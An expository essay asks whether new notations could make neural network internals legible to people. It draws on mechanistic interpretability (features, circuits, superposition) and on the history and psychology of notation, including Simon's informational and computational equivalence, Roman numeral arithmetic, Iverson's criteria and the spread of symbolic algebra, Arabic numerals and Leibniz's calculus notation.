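# Can New Notations Make Neural Network Internals Legible to Humans over Time?

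## What there is to read inside a neural network, and the argument for new notations

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from random values and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are good enough. ChatGPT and Claude run on networks with billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a network can print all its numbers, but would learn almost nothing from reading them about what the network will do or why.

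Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a network, how it produces its behaviour. Most of its literature is about methods. A more basic question is whether networks are hard to understand because of the human mind or because of the way people currently write them down, and this question belongs as much to history and psychology as to computer science. A notation is a system of written marks with rules for combining and transforming them. The philosopher and mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that, by sparing the brain unnecessary work, "a good notation sets it free to concentrate on more advanced problems". Brown University's *Notation I*, a 2026 lecture in a course on tools for thought, opens with the remark. Whether Whitehead's claim holds for neural networks is an open question, and it helps to begin with what there is to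 write down.

### Weights, activations and the vector between layers

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A weight is a number, set during training, that determines how strongly one part of the network affects another, and it stays the same from one input to the next. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes anew for each input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input of the next.

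Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a list of numbers, a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which work in parallel: each head computes how much one position should draw on each of the others, and copies information across accordingly. The rest comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons that works on each position separately. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the vector at a given position after two layers is just this sum:

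starting vector + attention 1 + MLP 1 + attention 2 + MLP 2

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The running sum is a vector with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the vector has entries. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have added their results to the vector, and at that ratio they contain a hundred neurons for every entry. Printing the vector at that point shows only the total, not where each part came from.

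Weights and activations are numbers stored in a file or in a computer's memory, while features and circuits are researchers' descriptions of them. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually a direction in activation space, that researchers take to represent one concept. A direction is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation vector. To measure how strongly the feature is present, a researcher multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. One much-studied circuit is a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. If a word has appeared before, the pair finds what followed it last time and makes that continuation more likely.

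*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, requires that a feature's activation predict a concept and that turning the feature up or down change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Even a feature that meets both requirements may explain only part of how the model handles the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez, Wu and colleagues caution that other structures for refusal may exist that nobody has identified.

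Researchers turned to features because single neurons often seemed a poor unit of analysis. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons.

### Seven numbers and one symbol

Take a network with two neurons. The first computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. For x = 3 the neurons give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3 they give 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. Written as parameters (two input weights, two biases, two output weights and an output bias), the network is the first of these lists:

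```
1, −1,   0, 0,   1,   1, 0
2, −0.5, 0, 0,   0.5, 2, 0
```

The second list computes the same function as the first. Doubling the weight into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight out of it leaves the result unchanged, as does multiplying the incoming weight by any other positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number. Infinitely many lists therefore compute this function, and most pairs of them have no obvious resemblance.

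The network can be written as |x|, the absolute value of x. A reader who knows this notation can tell without calculating that the output at −41.7 is 41.7, that the output is never negative, and that the sign of the input does not matter. The weights hold the same information but make these inferences harder, and in that sense the two forms are not computationally equivalent.

The symbol |x| is also worse than the list of weights for some purposes. If someone deletes the second neuron, a reader can tell from the weights that the network now outputs 0 for every negative input. Nobody could work that out from |x|, because the symbol shows what the network computes but not how.

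### Why a large model has no rewriting to hand

The example was easy because someone picked the weights to compute a function that mathematicians had named long ago. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of real networks design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding these mechanisms to turning a compiled program, which also consists of numbers, back into source code that a person can read. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* (2026) argues that this comparison is weak because people wrote the source of ordinary software, whereas the "source" of a network never existed as text. Any readable version of a network would therefore be a new composition.

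Training can also produce a method that nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The transformer represented numbers as points around circles and combined them using sines and cosines, which researchers worked out only in retrospect. Trigonometry, a very old notation, could describe this method compactly, but even for a tiny network with one task, the notation didn't help until someone saw that it applied.

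It is also unclear which parts of a larger network the symbols should stand for. The obvious candidates (neurons, attention heads, layers) do not reliably line up with the steps of the computation, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose along these lines. Generalizing across inputs is also harder. In the two-neuron network, the same two lines of arithmetic cover every x. In larger models, researchers can now often trace why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, but that explanation may not hold for other prompts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from such explanations to general statements about the model. These weights are connections between features that arise because the features overlap, not because the computation needs them.

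Some of the trouble may come from inherited ways of writing models down. The usual mathematical descriptions of transformers mirror efficient computer code, and Elhage and colleagues expect a different form to be easiest for people to reason about. They rewrote attention in an equivalent form that would be far too slow to run in practice, and used it to make sense of models with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, a large model of that time, had 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of today's best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

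### Legibility and faithfulness

Whether a network is legible depends partly on who is reading it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) treats legibility as a property of the network itself, as people commonly do. Its design restricts each unit to detecting simple combinations such as "A and not B", so that every coordinate has a fixed meaning that a human can state. This is a reasonable engineering target, but it doesn't specify which humans should be able to read the network or what they can do once they have read it.

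A relational definition works better for the question about notations. Legibility is how accurately and quickly a reader with given training and a given notation can answer particular questions about a network. It therefore depends on the network, notation, reader, training, question and time. A child who has not met the bars in |x| can't read the two-neuron network written that way, but can after a short lesson. The same notation lets a reader answer questions about the network's outputs, but not about what happens when a neuron is removed. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that varied only the presentation. People looked at an image model either through its individual neurons or through a dictionary of patterns that an algorithm had extracted from its activations. They found the dictionary easier to make sense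 of, although the network was the same.

The definition of legibility needs to include time, because without it every network would count as legible. Anyone with a pencil can in principle run a network by hand. But a model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications per token, so a person doing one every ten seconds, without sleep, would take about 317 years to process a single token.

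Sharkey and colleagues similarly define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal with it. Both definitions require someone to get the answers right, so a feeling of insight by itself doesn't count as understanding.

Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which a description matches what the network computes, and it does not depend on the reader. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats ease of interpretation and faithfulness as two requirements on any explanation. Its extreme example of meeting only the second is the full chain of functions that a network applies to an input, which is a perfectly faithful explanation of the output but of no use to a person.

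The opposite failure, a description that is easy to read but wrong, is more dangerous because it gives the reader little reason to question it. Suppose training had left the second neuron in the example with an input weight of −0.9 instead of −1. The label |x| would be just as easy to read, but false for every negative input: at x = −10 the network gives 9. Anyone can check this in a network with seven numbers, but checking is much harder with billions. The thesis notes that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust unreliable models or distrust sound ones. Barez and colleagues report that many of the features that current methods extract may be non-causal or illusory. A label such as "the feature for blue" may fit every example a researcher looks at and still name something the network doesn't use. The usual check is to change the activation and see whether the network's behaviour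 changes accordingly.

### The argument and what would refute it

The case for new notations comes down to four premises.

1. What people can understand depends on their notations, and not on biology alone.
2. Networks have structure that a compact notation can express faithfully.
3. People can learn to read that notation at an affordable cost.
4. The notation stays useful for long enough, and adds something that ordinary language and AI readers (AI systems that inspect a network and report on it in words) do not.

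Therefore new notations can make the internals of neural networks legible to people over time. This is only a claim about what is possible. People may never invent these notations, and a single notation may not cover a whole model. Legibility is also relative to a question, so the argument might succeed for some questions about a network and fail for others.

Hardly anyone would claim that notation makes no difference to anybody, but premise 1 would be in doubt if people who received the same information in different notations, with equal practice in each, answered the same questions equally well. Another finding would weaken it nearly as much: notation might help a great deal with arithmetic and algebra, while some fixed limit, such as how many interacting parts a person can track at once, kept people from answering the questions that matter about networks, whatever the notation.

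Premise 2 fails if the shortest faithful description of a network is about as long as its list of weights. Proving this of a real model would be very hard, because failing to find a short description does not show that none exists. Evidence against the premise is more likely to accumulate case by case, as candidate notations that look neat give wrong predictions when researchers intervene on the network. Researchers still disagree about the premise. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks and that the field misread the evidence for hopeless tangling. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Barez and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some computations have no faithful description in ordinary language. That would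 not refute the premise, because a short description could use other notation, as |x| does.

A fair test of premise 3 needs a notation that already satisfies premise 2, and nobody has one for large models. The premise would be refuted if people studied such a notation under good teaching, for about as long as a medical specialist trains, and then did no better than beginners on networks they had not seen before. Good scores on the networks from their lessons would not change this, since memory could explain them. Whether the training is "affordable" also depends on how many people need it. Several years of study each might be acceptable if a few hundred auditors are enough, but a month may be too much if every engineer who uses a model has to read it.

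Premise 4 requires both that a notation last and that people need it. Networks might change so fast that each notation is obsolete before anyone has written the textbook. Or a notation might last but be superfluous. To test this, a study could give one group the notation and another group plain-language summaries and an AI system to question. If the second group answers questions about the network as accurately and as fast as the first, the notation adds nothing for those questions, even if the other three premises hold. The study would have to score answers against the network itself, because a plain-language summary is easy to read whether or not it is true.

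## What a notation adds when the information stays the same

To test premise 1, that understanding depends on notation as well as biology, we need a way to tell when two notations hold the same information. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed one in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). Two representations are informationally equivalent if someone could construct each from the other without losing information. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same inferences take about the same amount of computation from either one.

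Simon's example is a rectangle ABCD whose side AB is twice as long as BC. A line EF joins the midpoints of the two long sides, a diagonal runs from A to C, and the problem is to determine whether EF and AC cross inside the rectangle. A solver who has only this description and the axioms of plane geometry must prove that they do. A solver with coordinates can put A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (2, 1), and combine x = 1 with y = x/2 to get the point (1, ½). A solver with a drawing can see the lines cross. The three versions contain the same information, but for most people the drawing takes by far the least work.

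Some rewritings lose information. A line drawing of a wire cube doesn't show which of two faces is nearer, so nobody can recover the cube from it with certainty, though anyone who has the cube can make the drawing. Similarly, nobody can recover the two-neuron network's weights from |x| alone, so |x| is informationally equivalent to the weights only for questions about the network's output.

A rearrangement of the seven numbers, on the other hand, loses nothing:

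```
             in   bias   out
neuron 1      1     0     1
neuron 2     −1     0     1
output bias   0
```

A reader who wants to work out what happens when someone deletes neuron 2 has to pick out the second, fourth and sixth numbers in the original list (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), but can simply cross out a row in the table. The table saves little effort in this example, but in a layer with thousands of neurons, the numbers for a single neuron may be millions of places apart in the file.

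### Why a diagram can save search

Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, traces Simon's distinction to a 1970s dispute over whether the mind contains anything like images. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, applied the distinction to marks on paper. They divide problem solving into searching for relevant items, recognizing that a rule applies to them, and drawing the inference. A change of notation may make the first two much easier without changing the inferences.

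Larkin and Simon's main example is a problem with two weights hanging from three pulleys and several ropes. The task is to find the ratio of the weights when nothing moves. They wrote the problem out as a list of short statements, such as "weight W1 hangs from rope Rp", and supplied four rules of statics. Under one rule, a rope has the same tension on both sides of a pulley. Under another, a rope holding up a pulley carries the sum of the tensions on its two sides. If the first weight is 1, the rules give rope tensions of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4, one after another. The second weight hangs from a rope with tension 1 and a rope with tension 4, so it must be 5.

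These seven steps are the same whether the solver works from the list or from a diagram. Larkin and Simon count 138 times that a solver using the list has to consult a statement. The first step alone accounts for 25, because the rule applies only if no other rope supports the weight, and confirming this means checking every statement. In the diagram, whatever touches the weight is drawn next to it, so the solver moves from each rope to its neighbours and never has more than two places to look. The diagram also doesn't need labels such as "Rp", because a rope's location identifies it.

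The 138 comes from a model of a solver who reads the list in order with no index, not from measurements of people. A person with a highlighter would do better. But the list clearly creates extra work, because it scatters things that the solver needs together.

A geometry problem shows how a drawing can save work in recognition. Two lines cross between two parallel lines, one of them bisects the other, and the solver has to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent. The problem statement mentions hardly any of the angles and segments that the theorems refer to. Larkin and Simon's computer program started with 15 items and took 41 steps to add 78 more, just to list the points, segments, angles and triangles that anyone would see in a drawing. The geometric reasoning itself took five steps. Larkin and Simon assume that a person looking at a drawing picks out the 78 items with almost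 no effort. Much of their argument depends on this assumption, which is plausible for triangles but much less so for a drawing with ten thousand crossing lines.

A diagram is also useful only to a reader who knows how to use it. Anyone can see that a square on a chessboard is empty, but a strong player sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side. Larkin and Simon argue that physics students often refuse to draw diagrams because a student who hasn't learned to make inferences from a diagram gets nothing out of it. Whether two notations are computationally equivalent therefore depends on the reader's skills, and so does whether a notation is legible.

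### Vocabularies, pictures and calculating tools

A vocabulary can aid thinking without being a notation. *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (Iverson, 1979) credits the naming systems of Lavoisier in chemistry and Linnaeus in botany with stimulating later research. But a reader can't combine the names of two plants to calculate something about a third. Chemical formulas allow this kind of step, since a reader can check from 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O that no atoms have gone missing without knowing what the substances look like.

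A picture becomes a notation when it has rules. In physics, a free-body diagram uses arrows to represent forces, and the rule is to include every force on one object and no forces on anything else. Larkin and Simon observe that beginners often break this rule, for example by drawing the force that car A exerts on car B in the diagram for car A. The resulting diagram may look just as good, but adding up its arrows no longer gives the equation of motion.

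A calculating tool can produce an answer without recording the steps. For centuries Europeans calculated by moving counters on a board and used written numerals for the question and the result. According to PIMS's *How did the Romans Calculate?*, a German textbook from as late as 1550 would show a multiplication only as 199 times 653 equals 129,947. The steps were patterns of counters, which were lost when the next calculation began. Written long multiplication keeps the steps, so a reader can go back and find a mistake.

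A notation can also be a tool. Iverson designed APL as a notation for teaching and writing before it became a programming language, and he argued that an ideal notation should also run on a computer. Separating the two roles still matters when judging evidence, because if people with an abacus outperform people with pen and paper, their advantage may come from the device rather than from how the numbers are written.

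### Multiplying in Roman numerals

Numerals are the most familiar case of different notations for the same information, and Roman numerals are commonly considered hopeless for arithmetic. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1993) opens with the remark that everyone knows 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (Schlimm and Neth, 2008) checks this by writing out step-by-step procedures for both systems and comparing the work involved.

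In Arabic numerals the addition goes column by column from the right: 0 + 2 is 2, 2 + 1 is 3, 9 + 1 is 10, so write 0 and carry 1, and 3 plus the carried 1 is 4. The result is 4032. In Roman numerals, with 4 written as IIII rather than IV, the adder first puts all the symbols together in order of size and then exchanges groups of small symbols for larger ones:

```
MMMDCCCCXX + CXII
MMMDCCCCCXXXII      all symbols together
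MMMDDXXXII          five Cs make a D
MMMMXXXII           two Ds make an M
```

Adding this way requires no addition table, only knowledge of the order of the seven symbols and six exchange rules, from "five Is make a V" to "two Ds make an M". But the Roman forms are longer, using 14 symbols for the two numbers where Arabic numerals use seven digits.

For 56 × 72, an Arabic multiplier looks up four products of single digits (6 × 2, 5 × 2, 6 × 7 and 5 × 7), takes care of the carrying, and gets 112 and 3920, which remain to be added. The Roman multiplier multiplies every symbol of LVI by every symbol of LXXII. That makes 15 products:

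```
        L     X    X    I    I
L      MMD    D    D    L    L
V      CCL    L    L    V    V
I       L     X    X    I    I
```

Collecting the symbols gives MM DDD CC LLLLLL XX VV II. Two Vs make an X, six Ls make three Cs, the resulting five Cs make a D, and the resulting four Ds make two Ms. The result is MMMMXXXII, or 4032. The procedure is easy, and the multiplier never has to hold a number in mind.

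| For 56 × 72 | Arabic | Roman |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the two factors | 4 | 8 |
| Single-symbol products to look up | 4 | 15 |
| Entries in the full multiplication table | 100 | 49 |
| Symbols written in the partial products | 7 | 19 |
| Symbols in the answer | 4 | 9 |

The multiplication table to memorize is smaller in Roman numerals because there are seven symbols instead of ten. Excluding products with I, 0 or 1, and counting pairs like 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 once, the Roman table has 21 facts and the Arabic table has 36. But some Roman entries are unwieldy: M × M is a million, which would take a thousand Ms to write without additional symbols.

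Schlimm and Neth broke the procedures down into elementary steps of memory, attention and writing. They found that Roman numerals require less memory from the person calculating than Arabic numerals do, but more steps on paper. They conclude that the two systems are informationally equivalent and computationally similar, though they acknowledge that many people dispute this claim.

How similar Roman and decimal arithmetic are depends on how much weight each kind of step gets. In the additive Roman form, a decimal digit becomes 2.5 symbols on average (none for 0, five for 9). Adding therefore involves about two and a half times as many symbols, and multiplying about six times as many single-symbol products. These ratios don't get worse as the numbers get longer, if there are symbols for the larger units. Simon allowed for a weaker kind of computational equivalence, in which one representation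 requires a fixed multiple of the work the other does, and Roman numerals come close to meeting it. Tally marks are far from meeting it, because 4032 takes 4032 strokes and every additional digit multiplies the work by ten.

Computing six times as many products is still a serious handicap for someone who multiplies all day and knows the decimal table by heart. For someone who never learned the table, the Roman procedure could well be easier. We can't tell from Schlimm and Neth's counts, which come from analyzing the procedures, not from timing people with equal practice in each. But the counts do show that written multiplication in Roman numerals was feasible, contrary to common belief. The comparison therefore supports only a more modest claim about the power of notation, that Arabic numerals are shorter and, for a trained person, faster.

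### What the paper holds and what the reader has to remember

Zhang and Norman approach numerals through external representations, which are marks or objects outside the head that hold part of the information a task needs. They developed the idea for tasks in general in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994). Applied to numerals, it raises the question of which parts of a number readers can see on the page and which they have to supply.

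Most written number systems show both a count and the unit being counted, such as tens or hundreds. In 447, the shape of the middle digit means four and its position means tens. Egyptian scribes repeated signs, so the number of signs gave the count and their shape gave the unit. The ancient Greeks used a separate letter for each combination of count and unit. The letter τ meant 300, and no part of it stands for just the three or just the hundreds.

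Zhang and Norman divide the multiplication of two such terms into five steps. For the 5 in 56 and the 7 in 72 they are:

1. Find the power of ten for each digit: 1 and 1.
2. Add the powers: 2.
3. Find the value of each digit: 5 and 7.
4. Multiply the values: 35.
5. Attach the power to the product: 3500.

With Arabic numerals, the positions of the digits on paper handle steps 1, 2 and 5, and only the digit values and the multiplication table have to be remembered. Someone multiplying ν (50) by ο (70) in Greek numerals had to do all five steps mentally. Zhang and Norman conclude that Arabic numerals are more efficient for multiplication than Greek ones.

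This seems to conflict with Schlimm and Neth, since a Roman symbol also combines a value and a power in one shape. But someone multiplying Roman numerals can skip separating the two and just remember that X times L is D. This shortcut works because there are only seven symbols. The Greek system had 27 letters for numbers below a thousand, so a table of all their products would have 729 entries. Whether combining two kinds of information in one mark matters therefore depends on how many marks there are.

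Zhang and Norman also ask whether a mark has the same kind of structure as the thing it represents. Seven strokes are visibly more than three, but nothing about the shape of 7 makes it look larger than 3, so readers of Arabic numerals have to memorize the order of the digits. A mark can also mislead by having structure that the thing it represents lacks. If a chart uses large and small circles only to distinguish two categories, people may take the large ones to stand for more of something.

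Place value also leaves some information implicit. Lengnink and Schlimm, in *Learning and understanding numeral systems* (2010), point out that the two 5s in 505 look identical but mean 500 and 5, whereas an X in a Roman numeral of this kind is worth ten wherever it appears. They analysed recurring mistakes in children's written sums. Some children add 43 and 26 and get 15, which is 4 + 3 + 2 + 6. Others write 88 + 39 = 1117, putting 11 for the tens next to 17 for the units. In both cases, the children treat a digit as if its position made no difference. In one analysis they cite, 67% of the errors were in carrying.

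They argue that the fixed values make Roman numerals easier to learn, and note that some German schoolbooks teach decimal addition with pictures of grouped blocks that work almost exactly like Roman numerals. The argument is based on mistakes in decimal sums, not on a comparison with children who learned Roman arithmetic. Still, it shows that a notation can be fast for experts because it leaves out something that beginners need to see. Experts have to know both what the marks mean and which manipulations are allowed, but children can learn the manipulations well enough to get many sums right without knowing what the marks mean.

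### Iverson's five criteria

Iverson proposed five characteristics of a good notation, but did not claim the list was complete. His examples are in APL, where `⍳5` produces the numbers 1 to 5 and `+/` adds up whatever follows it.

- Ease of expressing what comes up in a problem. The number of balls in a triangle with five rows is `+/⍳5`, which is 15, and a small change, `+/+\⍳5`, gives the 35 balls in the corresponding pyramid.
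- Suggestiveness, which means that a formula from one problem hints at another. 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 × 5 suggests that 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 also deserves a short form, 2⁵.
- Subordination of detail. If **p** = (2, 3, 5) lists prices and **q** = (2, 1, 2) lists quantities, then **p** · **q** = 17 is the whole bill, however many items are on it.
- Economy, or many ideas from few symbols. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the ordinary sign in p ≤ q also expresses "if p then q".
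- Amenability to formal proof. Adding S = 1 + 2 + … + n to the same sum written backwards gives 2S = n(n + 1), so S = n(n + 1)/2.

Iverson supports the criteria with worked examples rather than experiments, and the criteria can conflict with each other. An APL expression hides so much detail that a reader who hasn't learned the symbols can't guess its meaning. Applying the criteria also requires already knowing which ideas come up in the problem. Mathematicians, for instance, were adding up rows of numbers long before Iverson wrote the operation in two characters.

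### What a notation hides

A notation that makes one question easy often makes another harder, even when no information is missing. Iverson describes writing whole numbers as the exponents of their prime factors. With places for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the number 7350 = 2 × 3 × 5² × 7² becomes (1, 1, 2, 2), and 3087 = 3² × 7³ becomes (0, 2, 0, 3). Adding the entries multiplies the numbers, and taking the smaller entry in each place gives their greatest common divisor, (0, 1, 0, 2), or 147. Both operations take more work in decimal numerals. But in this notation it isn't obvious which number is larger, and adding them is hard. Their sum is 10,437, or 3 × 7² × 71, which can't be written with only these four places.

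*New research reveals the cognitive hurdles created by our number systems* (Pelland, 2025) gives a milder example from everyday life. Most people can say at once that 2.4 litres is 2,400 millilitres, but not that 2.4 hours is 144 minutes. Decimal notation suits units that come in tens but obscures those that come in sixties, so how well it works depends on what people use it to describe.

A notation that can express more can also be harder to draw conclusions from. In the supply and demand graph that Larkin and Simon discuss, the supply line slopes up, the demand line slopes down, and the price settles where they cross. If the government taxes producers by k dollars per item, the supply line moves up by k, and a reader can see straight away that the price rises by less than k and that people buy less. Reaching the same conclusion in algebra takes several lines. With supply p = a + bq and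 demand p = c − dq, where p is the price, q the quantity and the other letters positive constants, the tax replaces a with a + k, and solving for the new price shows that it rises by kd/(b + d), which is less than k.

The algebra, however, gives the exact amount, holds for every pair of straight lines of this kind, and extends to a hundred goods whose prices affect one another. The graph has to show particular lines with particular slopes, and it can plot only two quantities.

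Formal logic has an extreme version of this problem. If a formula contains only simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", a reader can check whether it is always true by making a table of all the possibilities, which has eight rows for three statements. A richer notation with "for all", "there exists" and relations between objects can express most of mathematics, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula in that notation, whether it is always true.

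Iverson's advice on economy reflects a similar tension, since a notation becomes more useful as it covers more topics but less useful as its users have to remember more vocabulary and grammar. A notation that could describe any mechanism in any neural network might therefore support few quick inferences. Sines and cosines made the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic easy to analyze, but only because its method happened to consist of rotations.

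## What the history of mathematical notation shows

Counting the steps in a procedure shows how much work a notation could save, but not what happens when people change notations. The history of mathematics contains many such changes and is the usual evidence for premise 1. It is good evidence that notation matters, but weaker evidence of how much, because notation rarely changed without other things changing at the same time.

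### Algebra from words to letters

The ninth-century mathematician al-Khwārizmī wrote algebra without symbols. One of his best-known problems asks for a number whose square, together with ten times the number, makes 39. His method is to halve the ten, multiply the resulting 5 by itself, add the 25 to 39, take the square root of 64 and subtract 5 from the 8, which leaves 3. Here is the problem in both forms, with the solution in modern symbols:

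```
In words:    a square and ten of its roots equal thirty-nine

In symbols:  x² + 10x = 39
             x² + 10x + 25 = 64
             (x + 5)² = 64
             x + 5 = 8
             x = 3
```

The recipe in words gives the right answer but doesn't show why to add 25, and al-Khwārizmī justified it separately with a drawing of squares and rectangles. In the symbolic version, a reader can see that adding 25 turns the left side into a square. Letters can also replace the 10 and the 39, so one line covers every problem of this kind. For any positive b and c, x² + bx = c has the solution x = √((b/2)² + c) − b/2.

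Høyrup's *The several faces and the interlaced roots of the "New Algebra"* compares al-Khwārizmī's algebra with Leonhard Euler's in the eighteenth century. Al-Khwārizmī had one unknown, no power above the square, and only definite numbers as coefficients (the multipliers of the unknown). Euler could use as many unknowns and powers as he needed, and coefficients with no fixed value. He also had the parenthesis, which let him treat a compound expression like x + 5 as a single item, while al-Khwārizmī had to do this indirectly.

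Italian teachers of commercial arithmetic were already applying algebra to exchange and partnership problems in the early fourteenth century. *Hesitating progress* (Høyrup, 2010) traces a slow development towards symbols in their tradition from about 1300 to 1550. In 1591 François Viète began using letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones. The Mathematical Association of America reproduces the page on which he introduced this notation, which uses vowels for the unknowns.

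Viète used letters to stand for amounts, though he still wrote much of his algebra in words, such as "A quadratum, + B in A, + B quadrato" for what is now A² + BA + B². Earlier writers had used a letter such as Q, for the square of the unknown, much as people use the word "euro", according to the magazine Research Outreach. Q named a kind of thing and became an amount only with a number in front of it, as in 1Q. René Descartes built on Viète's use of letters in *La Géométrie* (1637), where he wrote x, y and z for unknowns, a, b and c for known quantities, and raised numbers for higher powers. A modern reader can follow most of his equations.

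In the same book, Descartes used equations to describe curves. Schlimm, in *Mathematical Notations*, warns against treating this as a change of notation. The equation y = mx + b directly describes pairs of numbers, and it describes a line only because a system of coordinates assigns a point to each pair. The new idea was the link between algebra and geometry. Macbeth (2004) questions the view that Viète could have done what Descartes did. On that view, Descartes only had to improve the symbols, drop what remained of the ancient view of numbers and figures, and apply the symbols to curves. Macbeth is right to question this, because giving up an ancient view of number takes much more than a change of symbols.

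### The slow spread of Arabic numerals

The ten digits originated in fifth-century India and reached the Mediterranean around the eighth century, according to *The spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals in the tradition of European practical mathematics* (Danna, 2019). In 1202 Leonardo of Pisa, known as Fibonacci, completed a comprehensive account of them in Latin.

*Figuring Out* (Danna, 2021) traces the spread of Arabic numerals through 1,280 texts on practical arithmetic written between the late thirteenth century and 1600. The tradition began in Italy, where merchants had started to run international businesses from home by letter. They used bills of exchange to make payments abroad and to lend money at interest. The Church forbade such lending, so they hid the interest inside two currency conversions. Their profits depended on small differences in exchange rates. Arabic numerals came with a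 way of writing fractions, made multiplication and division easier, and let merchants check their written steps.

The manuals spread north from Italy over land. Northern Germany and England adopted them only after 1550, and the numerals were still not in wide use in England in 1600. Yet English biblical texts had used the digits to number sections since the early thirteenth century, according to the Asian Review of Books review of Danna's book *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*. So the numerals were available in England for more than three centuries before most people there calculated with them.

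One reason for the delay is that the new numerals did not suit every task. The same review mentions that a base-ten system fitted medieval weights and measures badly. English money had 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound, so 7 pence plus 8 pence made 1 shilling and 3 pence, and carrying at ten gave the wrong result.

The anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis argues that societies adopt or abandon number systems for many social reasons, not for efficiency alone. In an interview with Grace East about his book *Reckonings*, he said that nobody in western Europe seems to have complained in writing about the inefficiency of Roman numerals until the late seventeenth century, long after they had been replaced. Most people calculated with counters, so they had little reason to mind if written arithmetic was slow. He attributes the replacement to changes in education, commerce and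 literacy between 1400 and 1600. Prestige could also matter. Schlimm cites the medieval mathematician al-Uqlīdisī, who reported that many people found decimal calculation unbecoming because scribes usually did it on a dust-covered board, and who recommended ink and paper instead.

Danna and Chrisomalis largely explain different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. The Tuscan merchants had a calculating problem that made the new numerals worth learning. Most people who wrote numbers had no such problem and adopted the numerals later, as schools and printed books spread. Danna adds that the merchants kept their Roman numerals and counting boards, and probably switched between systems as convenient. If so, their switching is better evidence for an effect of notation than the eventual dominance of Arabic numerals, because the same people had both systems and chose between them by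 task.

### Newton's dots and Leibniz's d

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz independently developed calculus, the mathematics of rates of change, in the late seventeenth century. Newton wrote the rate at which x changes over time as ẋ. In Leibniz's notation, the same rate is dx/dt, which shows both the quantity that changes, x, and the quantity it changes with, t.

Suppose an oil slick is a circle with radius r and area A = πr². In Leibniz's notation, the area grows at the rate

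dA/dt = dA/dr × dr/dt = 2πr × dr/dt

The two dr's appear to cancel, as they would in fractions, which makes the rule easy to remember. With dots the result is shorter, Ȧ = 2πrṙ. But a dot doesn't show the second variable, so the same symbol could stand for the rate at which a room's temperature changes over time or along the room's length. Schlimm therefore considers Leibniz's notation easier to extend, and Newton's preferable for people who only need rates over time, as physicists often do. Leibniz's notation can also mislead beginners, who commonly cancel the d's in dy/dx as if they were numbers.

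British mathematicians kept Newton's dots for more than a century. Robert Woodhouse introduced Leibniz's notation to England in an 1803 book, but few followed him. In 1812 a group of Cambridge students including Charles Babbage, John Herschel and George Peacock founded the Analytical Society to promote it. The society had dissolved by 1814, but in 1816 Peacock and Herschel finished Babbage's translation of a French calculus textbook. In 1817 Peacock used Leibniz's symbols in the Cambridge examination. Two years later a vicar, D. M. Peacock, warned the university against "merely algebraic or analytical speculations" in its examinations. Younger members of the university sided with the reformers, and by 1830 Leibniz's notation was widely used alongside the dots.

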